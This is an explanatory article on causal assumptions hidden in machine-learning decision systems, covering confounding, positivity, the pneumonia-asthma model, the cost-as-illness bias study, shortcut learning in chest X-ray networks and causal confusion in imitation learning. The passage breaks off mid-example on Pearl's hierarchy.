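# Hidden Causal Assumptions in Self-Learning Decision Systems and How They Can Be Reviewed

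## What it means for a decision system to rest on causal assumptions

A self-learning decision system is software that learns its decision rule from data instead of having a programmer write it, and the rule may keep changing once the system is in use. Banks use such systems to approve loans, hospitals to alert nurses to patients who may have sepsis, courts to inform decisions about release before trial, and colleges to find students who may drop out. Most of these systems predict how likely an outcome is for a given person, and the organisation acts when the estimate is high enough. But the action is meant to change something, and whether it does is a question of cause and effect. The system's decisions therefore work as intended only if certain claims about what would happen under a given action are true. These claims are called causal assumptions, and developers rarely write them down.

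### From a risk score to an action

Take a college that wants fewer students to leave without a degree. From past records it fits a model R(X) = E[Y | X], the expected outcome Y (1 for dropping out, 0 for staying) given the recorded facts X about a student. An adviser then contacts every student whose score exceeds a threshold t. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, contrast two rules that a college in this position could follow. One picks people by baseline risk, meaning the risk they run if nobody steps in:

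act if E[Y(0) | X] > t

Here Y(0) is the outcome without the action and Y(1) the outcome with it. The other rule picks people by how much the action would help them. For a harmful outcome such as dropout, that is:

act if E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > t

Suppose one student has an 80 percent chance of leaving, which a meeting with an adviser would lower to 78, and another has a 40 percent chance, which the same meeting would lower to 20. Under the risk rule, the adviser meets the first student, even though the meeting would reduce that student's chance of leaving by only a tenth as much. Acting on the score therefore makes sense only if advising lowers dropout among students with high scores. If adviser hours are short and the college wants to prevent as many dropouts as it can, advising must also help those students more than it would others. The score can be accurate even if neither condition holds.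 Raji and colleagues accept that targeting by risk can be reasonable, because it protects the worst-off and because baseline risk is easier to estimate than an effect. They object to organisations making the choice by default when they adopt a tool somebody else built.

Results from education are mixed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. It also cites an observational study of Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System that suggested weak or no effects. The trial is the stronger evidence, but it tested an advising programme along with the data behind it, so it does not show that risk scores work in general.

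The threshold for treating a patient contains a causal claim. Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease, B the gain from treating a patient who has it, and C the loss from treating one who does not. Treatment is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C / (B + C). B is an effect of treatment, so setting the threshold properly requires a belief about that effect. In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer derived the best threshold for known probabilities and utilities, but *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) finds that practice since then has generally not followed them. Even a threshold of one half, which looks like a natural choice, is well justified only if the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful and the prediction model is correctly specified.

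### Observing and intervening

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the distinction its usual notation. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X is observed to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x from outside. X can be any variable, but for a decision system the most important one is the decision, D.

The two probabilities can differ a great deal. Suppose half of a college's students are motivated, and that 80 percent of the motivated students but only 20 percent of the others sign up for advising. Suppose 10 percent of the motivated students drop out, compared with 40 percent of the others, and advising has no effect on anyone. The dropout rate would then be 25 percent whether the college advised everybody or nobody. In the records, however, 16 percent of advised students drop out, compared with 34 percent of unadvised students, so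 an analyst could easily conclude that advising roughly halves the dropout rate. Motivation is a confounder because it influences both the decision and the outcome, which distorts the apparent effect of the decision.

A structural causal model makes this explicit with one equation per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and of chance. With M for motivation and U for the chance terms, the college's model is:

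M = U_M
D = f_D(M, U_D)
Y = f_Y(M, D, U_Y)

The matching causal diagram has the arrows M → D, M → Y and D → Y. In the invented numbers, D has no effect on Y, but an analyst would not know that beforehand. The intervention do(D = 1) replaces the second equation with D = 1, deletes every arrow into D and leaves the rest of the model unchanged (*Reconciling Causality and Statistics*, 2020). Everyone then gets advising, so motivated students no longer select themselves into it. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that statistical dependence runs along both the direct arrow and the path through the confounder, while the causal effect runs along the direct arrow only.

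If the college has measured motivation, it can compute the effect without intervening, by averaging over the whole student body:

P(Y | do(D = d)) = Σ_m P(Y | D = d, M = m) P(M = m)

With the numbers above, this gives 25 percent for both values of d, which is correct. An effect is identifiable when an analyst can compute it from the available data under stated assumptions, as in this example. Without a record of motivation, the effect is not identifiable in this model. More records of the same kind would not help, because different causal models can generate identical data (a later section gives the proof).

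Questions about a single person are harder still. A student who met an adviser and stayed might have stayed anyway. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what the student would have done without the meeting, because each person either meets an adviser or doesn't. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Under assumptions, they can instead estimate an average effect over people who share the same recorded characteristics.

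### The three standard assumptions

Liu and colleagues set out what an analyst has to grant before records of past decisions can yield such an effect.

The assumption of no unmeasured confounding holds that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, receiving the action is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it:

Y(d) ⊥ D | X, for d = 0 and d = 1

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Randomised trials secure this independence by design. It fails when, for example, a judge reacts to a defendant's demeanour, the demeanour is related to what the defendant does next, and no one records it.

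Positivity, or overlap, requires that every option has some chance of being taken for every kind of person:

P(D = d | X = x) ≥ ν > 0, for each d and every x that occurs

A college that has always advised every student on probation has no information about how such students do when left alone.

The last assumption, no interference, is that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. For n people, it reads:

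Y_i(d_1, …, d_n) = Y_i(d_i)

The assumption of no interference between people usually comes with a consistency condition, Y_i = Y_i(d) whenever D_i = d, which means that the recorded outcome is the person's potential outcome under the action they received. Statisticians call the two together the stable unit treatment value assumption. Advising violates it if one student's extra hour is taken from another student's advising time.

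Granted all of this, the effect of the action equals a difference between two quantities that an analyst can compute from records:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] = E[Y | D = 1, X] − E[Y | D = 0, X]

An analyst can use the data to check whether both options occurred for each kind of person, but not whether there is a confounder that nobody recorded. In most social settings, the assumption that no such confounder exists is the one to worry about.

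### Assumptions that nobody stated

Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning*, a comment in *Nature Computational Science*, that decisions based on a model like the college's depend on causal assumptions, even though a developer might say the model only predicts. The value of a decision depends on what would happen under each option, and data never contain the outcome of the option not taken. They therefore separate the causal estimand, the effect an organisation needs to know, from the statistical estimand, the quantity that data can in principle supply. An organisation that acts on the statistical estimand is using it as a guide to the causal one. The system therefore rests on the assumption that the two match, even if nobody has defended or documented that assumption.

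Using a threshold rule typically means assuming either that the decision does not influence the outcome, or that someone already knows the effect of the action at each level of baseline risk. Also, if staff were already helping the people in the records, a model fitted to those records can understate the danger of leaving similar people without help. This happened with a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk.

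Kern and colleagues allow that prediction alone may sometimes suffice, as in hospital discharge. Sending a patient home or keeping them typically does not alter the course of the underlying disease, so a good forecast of that course may be all the doctor needs. Raji and colleagues use a simpler example from the economics literature, the decision to carry an umbrella. Umbrellas are known to keep people dry, so a forecast of rain is enough. Both examples still rest on causal claims. The umbrella's effect on the person under it and its lack of effect on the weather are too obvious to need stating, but the claim about discharge is less certain. It may hold for the disease itself, but monitoring on the ward can change whether a patient is readmitted or dies, which are outcomes a hospital might predict instead. Kern and colleagues want the assumption stated even for discharge, in case an unnoticed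 feedback loop undermines it.

Kern and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not show that every predictive system works badly. They regard models built without causal reasoning as heuristics, which may be defensible when little is at stake. For decisions about safety, health or legal outcomes, they treat an unverifiable causal assumption as a red flag against deployment. They also warn that a formal causal model can create false confidence when the causal relationships are pure speculation, as when a marketing system attributes seasonal sales to a promotion. Stating an assumption makes it possible to check, but adds no evidence that it is true.

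### What a reviewer may be asking about

A reviewer of the college's system could be examining what its designers assumed, what the network came to depend on, or what is true of the students.

The designers may have assumed that advising lowers dropout, and a reviewer can find that assumption by reading the design documents or asking them. The network may have learned to give higher scores to students who live far from campus, even though no designer thought about distance. This is a learned dependence, meaning a way the trained model's output varies with its inputs, and a reviewer finds it by examining or testing the model. Whether distance makes students leave, and whether a meeting would keep them, are facts about students, and establishing them requires studying students. These answers can differ, because designers can hold a true belief that the network does not reflect, and a network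 can closely fit a pattern in the data that has no causal basis.

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, find that research on interpreting models often confuses auditing a model with using it to learn about the world. An auditor is sceptical of the model and checks it against facts or norms, whereas a scientist has to trust the model before learning from it. The two goals, they write, "must not be conflated". On their account, even a successful inference from model to world reveals only associations unless the scientist brings in further assumptions.

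*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of a model that is causally transparent but not causally reliable. The model judges whether a coloured digit is odd or even using two readable concepts, the number and its colour. A user can see the whole structure of the decision, which makes the model causally transparent. Causal reliability requires that structure to match the mechanisms in the world, and this one doesn't, because colour has nothing to do with whether a number is odd or even.

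### Why fitted weights do not read as statements

Most models are even harder to inspect. A deep neural network has an input layer, an output layer and several hidden layers between them, each made up of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In supervised training, the most common kind for risk scores, the weights start at arbitrary values. The training program compares the network's outputs with the recorded answers, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. An input that helps reduce the error gains influence whether or not it causes the outcome.

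Freiesleben and colleagues compare a linear model with a neural network, using data on Portuguese school students. The linear model predicts a student's mathematics grade as 10.46 plus 0.77 for each point by which the student's Portuguese grade exceeds the average. This means that a student one point higher in Portuguese tends to be about three quarters of a point higher in mathematics, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. This is only an association, so it does not follow that Portuguese lessons would raise mathematics grades. A three-layer network with access to all the recorded attributes cuts the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but its weights cannot be interpreted in this way. A high weight might raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights. Single units do not reliably represent single ideas either. In one well-known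 image network, the same unit responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees.

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out that a deep network is mathematically fully transparent, since anyone who has the file can write out the entire function. But the function doesn't come with an interpretation in terms of the thing it is supposed to model, so a reviewer can't read an assumption such as "advising lowers dropout" directly from the weights.

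### Kinds of opacity

People call a system opaque for different reasons, and the remedies differ. *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises the standard distinctions, which the sociologist Jenna Burrell drew in 2016. Opacity can come from intentional concealment, from a user's lack of technical knowledge, or from a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. A court order can end concealment, and training or a hired expert can make up for missing knowledge. Neither removes the mismatch, which even an expert with full access faces.

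Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, is concerned with networks whose steps interact in such a way that nobody can trace an output back to particular factors. He sets aside programs that are simply too long for anyone to check line by line in a lifetime. The number of systems can also overwhelm a reviewing body that could handle any one of them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites the US Food and Drug Administration, with more than 1,250 devices, as an example. More staff would ease that problem but would do little about the one Peters describes.

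Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, calls opacity shallow when only the people affected do not know what the system does, standard when the analysts do not know either, and deep when the analysts could not possibly find out. When a bank tells a customer only that "the system has decided", the opacity may be shallow, in which case the bank could end it whenever it chose.

*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) gives a definition of opacity that covers all these sources. A system is opaque to a person to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. Grasping such an explanation means knowing what caused the outcome and how the outcome would differ if the cause did. A rejected job applicant who learns that better references would have got her the job has an explanation of this kind, even if the word "reference" appears nowhere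 in the code. By this definition, opacity is a matter of degree and varies from person to person. But the applicant's explanation covers only what caused the system's decision. It does not show whether people with good references go on to do the job well.

Some philosophers doubt that opacity sets machines apart. They cite experiments in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, were secretly handed the other photograph, and sincerely explained a choice they had not made. They argue that if people invent their reasons after the fact, it is unfair to ask more of software. Peters replies that giving a reason also commits people to it, and that they often act on it later, which makes them more predictable. Current explanation tools do not commit a network to its stated reasons in this way. Peters's reply is convincing as far as it goes, and he claims only that human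 decisions are sometimes more transparent. But the reply concerns how well a stated reason predicts later decisions, not whether the reason is true. A caseworker can act consistently on her stated reason, that advising helps, even if advising does not help.

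## How records of past decisions and substitute measures mislead a system

A model fitted to past records reproduces the patterns in those records, whatever caused them. Some patterns exist because doctors treated certain patients more aggressively than others. Others exist because an insurer recorded the cost of care instead of how ill people were, or because the X-rays of sick people came from different hospitals than the X-rays of healthy people. These patterns are real, so a model that reproduces them can do well on records held back for testing. But an organisation that acts on the model's output assumes that the pattern will hold under the new action, and often it won't.

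### Treatment that hides danger

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. The purpose was to help hospitals admit patients at high risk and treat the rest at home. The study used the records of 14,199 adult inpatients from 78 hospitals, about 11 percent of whom died. Clinical experts chose 46 facts about each patient for the models to use, including age, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. The team fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The main measure was how many of the predicted survivors died, since these were the patients who would be treated at home. When a model picked out about 30 percent of patients as survivors, fewer than 1.5 percent of them died, and the eight models' error rates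 were within one percentage point of each other.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why a project to predict pneumonia deaths rejected its most accurate models, which were neural nets. On one dataset, the neural net reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On another dataset, of 14,199 patients, the net's lead was only about 0.02. The nets were still strong candidates for a clinical trial. But the project was also evaluating a method that learns readable if-then rules, and on one dataset it learned that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying.

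Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care. That care worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. The researchers reasoned that if the rule-based method had learned this pattern, the neural nets must have learned it too. A hospital that relied on the nets could have sent asthmatic patients home without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

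An interview with Caruana in the North Carolina Medical Journal gives a second possible cause: people with asthma seek help as soon as they notice symptoms. Which cause had the larger effect matters because patients treated at home would keep some of the advantage of seeking help early, when they are less ill, but would lose all the benefit of intensive care. A model given only data on asthma and survival cannot separate the two effects.

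The team knew of three ways to repair the asthma error, each with a drawback. They could retrain the net without asthmatic patients, but then it would have no examples to draw on when one arrives. They could delete the asthma input, but this may fail if other inputs, such as wheezing, indicate asthma. They could also relabel the asthmatic patients in the data as deaths to reflect the care they had received, but Caruana and colleagues concede that this confuses receiving care with dying.

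The researchers rejected the nets because they could not tell what else the nets had learned, not because the repairs were poor. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a net could count pregnancy as protective without anyone noticing. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

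The worry about other patterns was reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to the 14,199 patients and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. They suspected these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients whose record showed zero for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test. In this database, zero meant either a normal result or no test, and Caruana and colleagues think doctors tended not to order the test for people who looked well. If so, the model's predictions were partly based on the doctors' judgement.

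Cooper and colleagues had put the central causal assumption in writing. They explained that using their predictions to decide who goes home requires assuming that a patient who is very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. In symbols, for a patient with characteristics x:

if P(death | do(hospital), X = x) is very low, then P(death | do(home), X = x) is very low

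This assumption fails for patients whose risk is low because of hospital care, such as those with asthma. The researchers needed it because their database covered only inpatients. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have supplied the missing outcomes, but the researchers judged this unethical because it would probably have sent home some severely ill people whom doctors would have admitted. They suggested instead giving a random selection of doctors access to the predictions and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

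### How an accurate forecast can raise the death rate

Some invented numbers show how large the damage could be. Suppose that asthmatic patients with pneumonia die at a rate of 8 percent in intensive care and 25 percent at home, and that 95 percent of them have been going to intensive care. Their death rate in the records is then:

0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 25% = 8.85%

Suppose also that 11 percent of other patients die. A model fitted to these records will correctly predict that asthmatic patients die less often. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 10 percent, all the asthmatic patients will go home, and deaths among them will rise from about 89 to 250 per 1,000.

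The forecast was accurate. In any test set from the old records, about 8.85 percent of asthmatic patients would die, just as the model predicted, and a larger set of records would only make that figure more precise. But the hospital needed a different quantity:

P(death | asthma) = 8.85%
P(death | do(home), asthma) = 25%

The first figure is an average over two treatments, weighted by how often doctors used each one in the past. It no longer applies once the hospital changes those proportions.

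If the records show where each patient stayed, an analyst could look separately at the 5 percent who remained at home. In practice, though, doctors would probably have kept the mildest cases at home, so the death rate in that group would understate the danger of keeping the other patients at home.

### Outcomes that exist for only one decision

Records often violate the positivity assumption because they contain nobody who received the other decision. In the North Carolina Medical Journal interview, Caruana imagines a policy of giving a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain kinds of heart disease. If staff follow the policy without exception, the records include no such patient who went without aspirin, so a model cannot learn from them how these patients do without it.

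Lenders have a similar problem because they observe repayment only from people they lent to. In another invented case, loan officers interview 100 applicants with almost no credit history and approve the 20 who make the best impression, of whom 18 repay. The bank does not record the impression, so a model fitted to the repayment records gives all applicants with almost no credit history a 90 percent chance of repaying. The bank then starts approving them all automatically. If 60 percent of the 80 applicants the officers would have rejected repay, the bank gets 18 + 48 = 66 repayments from 100 loans, not 90. The officers' choices hid the risk by limiting whose outcomes the bank could observe, whereas treatment in the hospital example hid it by changing what happened to the patients.

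Caruana claims in the interview that every machine-learning model ever trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are statistically true but wrong for the model's purpose. He has worked on such models since the 1990s, but he is speaking from experience, not from a count, and nobody could establish that the claim holds for every model. Even so, there is good reason to expect the fault in current models, because hospitals still give more care to patients who seem to be in danger, and withholding that care to get better data would usually be unethical. A more powerful learning method does not help, since it fits the same misleading pattern more closely.

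### Cost in place of illness

A substitute measure is a recorded quantity that developers use in place of the one that matters. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a case that affected millions of patients in the United States. Many health systems there run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million Americans a year.

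The health systems want to enrol the patients who will benefit most, which requires estimating the programme's effect. Instead, they assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so developers only have to predict need. The software in the study used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical spending in the next year, and the health system treated high predicted spending as a sign of high need. The system therefore assumed that patients with higher spending have greater needs and that patients with greater needs benefit more.

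Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually good access. They obtained the software's inputs, its scores and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment, and it asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers tested whether the scores were calibrated across race, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score R went on to have the same average outcome Y:

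E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

The software came close to passing when Y was spending. Black patients in the top 5 percent of scores went on to cost $35,541 on average, and White patients $34,059. The software failed when Y was illness, because Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

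The software did not use race as an input. The disparity arose because annual spending on Black patients was $1,801 lower than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare, and to problems in Black patients' relationship with the health system, including lower trust and doctors' perceptions of them. Even a perfect forecast of spending would have ranked Black patients too low for how ill they were.

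The study's best-known result is that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This figure comes from a simulation that repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) wrongly attributes the rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

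When the researchers did change the label, which is the outcome a model learns to predict, the shift was smaller. They trained three new models in the same way on different labels, and compared the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores:

| Label | Share of all spending in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
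|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models did reasonably well at finding high-cost and very ill patients, and a developer could defend any of the labels. Yet using illness instead of spending as the label nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group. Doctors could also consider patients' records before enrolling them, but they corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

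The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which reproduced them on its own data from 3,695,943 insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the label to an index combining health and cost, keeping the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. Since only the label had changed, this is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity. But changing the label did not test whether the sickest patients benefit most from the programme, so that assumption remained.

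Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the software as "competently predicting the wrong thing". In their August 2026 article, they say auditors should name every substitute measure in a system and explain why it represents the underlying goal. The article includes no measurements from a current system, so it does not show how common the fault is now. But a newer model would not remove the fault, because the error lies in what developers ask the model to predict.

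### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to it elsewhere. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease from chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what they were detecting (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021).

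The networks were trained on 408 positive X-rays from a public collection of images from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the style of lettering on the images, separated sick from healthy patients perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues call this worst-case confounding. They also built a second dataset from Spanish collections covering a single region, which they expected to be less confounded.

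Networks trained on either dataset did almost perfectly on new images from the same dataset and much worse on images from the other. DeGrave and colleagues report that AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one comparison and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over chance. This is a failure under distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a system and the data it is later applied to.

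DeGrave and colleagues checked several other possible causes of the drop. Simpler models did no better on the outside images, so the size of the network did not explain it. The two datasets might also have used different definitions of the disease, because images in publications are more likely to show visible signs of it. But the gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted such signs.

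The researchers then looked for the shortcuts with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side. To test whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The network's predicted chance of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one in two (log odds of −13.86 to −0.01). The prediction for the positive image fell, but the network still rated it as very likely positive. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of a negative image also raised the predicted odds, because patients in the positive images tended to be positioned that way.

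A test at an outside hospital does not catch every shortcut. Networks can infer a patient's sex from an X-ray, for example, even at a new hospital. If men and women have different infection rates in both places, a network that relies on sex will look accurate in both. DeGrave and colleagues therefore conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease, although they could not measure that share directly. The networks probably did little harm to patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

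The evidence on current models is better for this fault than for the previous two. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a tool that adds a chosen finding, such as a lung mass, to a real chest X-ray while leaving most of the rest unchanged. They used it to test several publicly available models, including two foundation models (large models trained on broad data for many tasks). In every model, adding one finding changed the predictions for unrelated ones. Even in Ark+, the foundation model least prone to this, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for all the tested findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

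Some of these increases may have been correct, because the editing tool often enlarged the heart when asked for something else. This enlargement would not explain why adding fluid in the lungs changed the prediction for a hernia. Training a model on both real and edited images reduced the problem and improved its AUC for five of the six findings in outside tests. But the new model tended to underrate a finding when another was present, probably because each edited image had only one addition.

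*Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* describes a more basic shortcut in a 2026 model that screens photographs of the eye for 15 diseases. Photographs of the same patient had ended up in both the training and the test data, so the model could score well by recognising patients. This was one reason it had an AUC between 0.95 and 0.99 in internal tests but was right in only 64.7 percent of 68 cases in a clinic. When the developers kept each patient's photographs in a single dataset, average AUC fell only from 0.976 to 0.934, but mean average precision, which is more sensitive to false alarms when a disease is rare, fell from 0.976 to 0.642. Some of the gap between the internal and clinic results also arose because the clinic saw a much higher proportion of healthy people than the test data contained.

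Other results are more encouraging. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reviews six studies, several of which found only small losses in performance at outside hospitals. For example, AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91 for a prostate cancer model and from 0.91 to 0.90 for a COVID-19 model that used CT scans. Six studies are not many, and a small loss is weak evidence that a model has no shortcuts, because some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. Better data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label in a COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

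### When more information makes a learner worse

Developers sometimes train a system to copy what experts do rather than to predict an outcome. This is called imitation learning. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the system learns a rule that maps each recorded situation to the action the expert took. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving such a system more information can make it perform worse.

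Their main illustration compares two models that learn to drive. One is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, and the other on the same images with the dashboard hidden. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Drivers who brake for a pedestrian usually keep braking for a while, so in the recordings the light predicts braking very well. The model trained with the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. But when this model drives, the light comes on only if the model has already braked, so it may never start braking. The model trained without the dashboard has to rely on the pedestrian, and it drives well.

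The previous moment is the confounder here, because the driver's earlier braking turned the light on and the earlier situation is also why the driver is still braking. Setting the light by hand would expose the mistake, since the driver's behaviour would not change:

P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake | do(light off))

A system that learns to copy caseworkers could make the same mistake if its training files include a form that caseworkers fill in only after deciding.

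De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and Atari games. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations, but gave one network in each pair the expert's previous action as well. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better on demonstrations it had not seen, yet scored worse when it played. They also cite earlier results from a realistic driving simulator. A model given the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one without it, but drove about half as far (145 against 269 on the study's distance measure) and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied widely between runs, so the difference in distance is more convincing.

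To fix this, they trained a single network that could act on any subset of its inputs. They then found the right subset either by letting the network act and measuring the reward, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where different subsets led to different actions. Both methods need information that the original recordings do not contain. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these experiments used simplified settings in which the researchers had added the misleading input themselves. It focuses on a form of the problem that arises without any such addition, the "copycat problem", in which a system that sees past observations learns to repeat its previous action.

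Causal confusion has persisted in newer systems. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026) lists driving models that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and general-purpose robot models that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Some researchers reject the causal explanation and blame feedback, in which a learner's own actions lead it into situations the expert's demonstrations did not cover. The two explanations are hard to separate because a misleading input causes errors only once the learner acts on its own. Under either explanation, according to the paper, each case has so far needed its own fix or repeated questions to an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. In the robot controller the paper analyses, copying an input exactly reproduces part of the training target, so even unlimited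 demonstrations would not remove the shortcut.

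## Why data and accuracy scores cannot show which causal assumptions are true

Two hypothetical models of a hospital treatment show why collecting more records may not answer a causal question. In both models, X is 1 for patients who receive the treatment and 0 for the rest, and Y is 1 for patients who recover.

In model A, the treatment works. A fair coin decides who receives it, and Y equals X with probability 0.8.

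In model B, the treatment has no effect. Half the patients have a hidden trait U, such as a strong constitution. Doctors treat exactly the patients who have it, so X = U. Y equals U with probability 0.8.

Both models lead a hospital to expect the same records for every 1,000 patients:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 400 | 100 |
| Untreated | 100 | 400 |

In both models, then, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.8 and P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.2. But the models disagree about what would happen if the hospital treated everyone:

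Model A: P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.8
Model B: P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5

In model B, treating everyone gives nobody the trait, so half of the patients recover, as before.

No quantity computed from these records can show which model is true, because every such quantity depends only on the four frequencies in the table. A program that uses treatment to predict recovery is right 80 percent of the time under either model, with an AUC of 0.8. A larger sample does not help, because each record is as probable under model A as under model B. By Bayes' theorem, a reviewer who starts out thinking the models equally likely should still think so after a million records.

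The records do rule out some answers. Half of the patients received the treatment and 80 percent of that half recovered, so at least 40 percent of all patients would recover if everyone received it. Nobody knows how the untreated half would have done with treatment, so the true figure could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent. Of the untreated half, 20 percent recovered, so by the same reasoning between 10 and 60 percent of all patients would recover if nobody received the treatment. The treatment's average effect therefore lies between −20 and +80 percentage points. When treatment and outcome are both yes-or-no variables, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so records like these cannot establish that a treatment has any average effect without further assumptions.

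### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three layers, often called seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing corresponds to P(Y | X = x) and doing to P(Y | do(X = x)). Imagining covers counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who took a drug and died would have lived without it. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example of predicting what would happen if a shop doubled a price. The shop cannot predict this from sales data alone, because customers would change their behaviour in response to the new price.

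*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) analyzes an invented drug at all three layers. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. In this example, only resistant patients show high blood pressure as a symptom, and doctors usually give the drug to patients who have it. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else.

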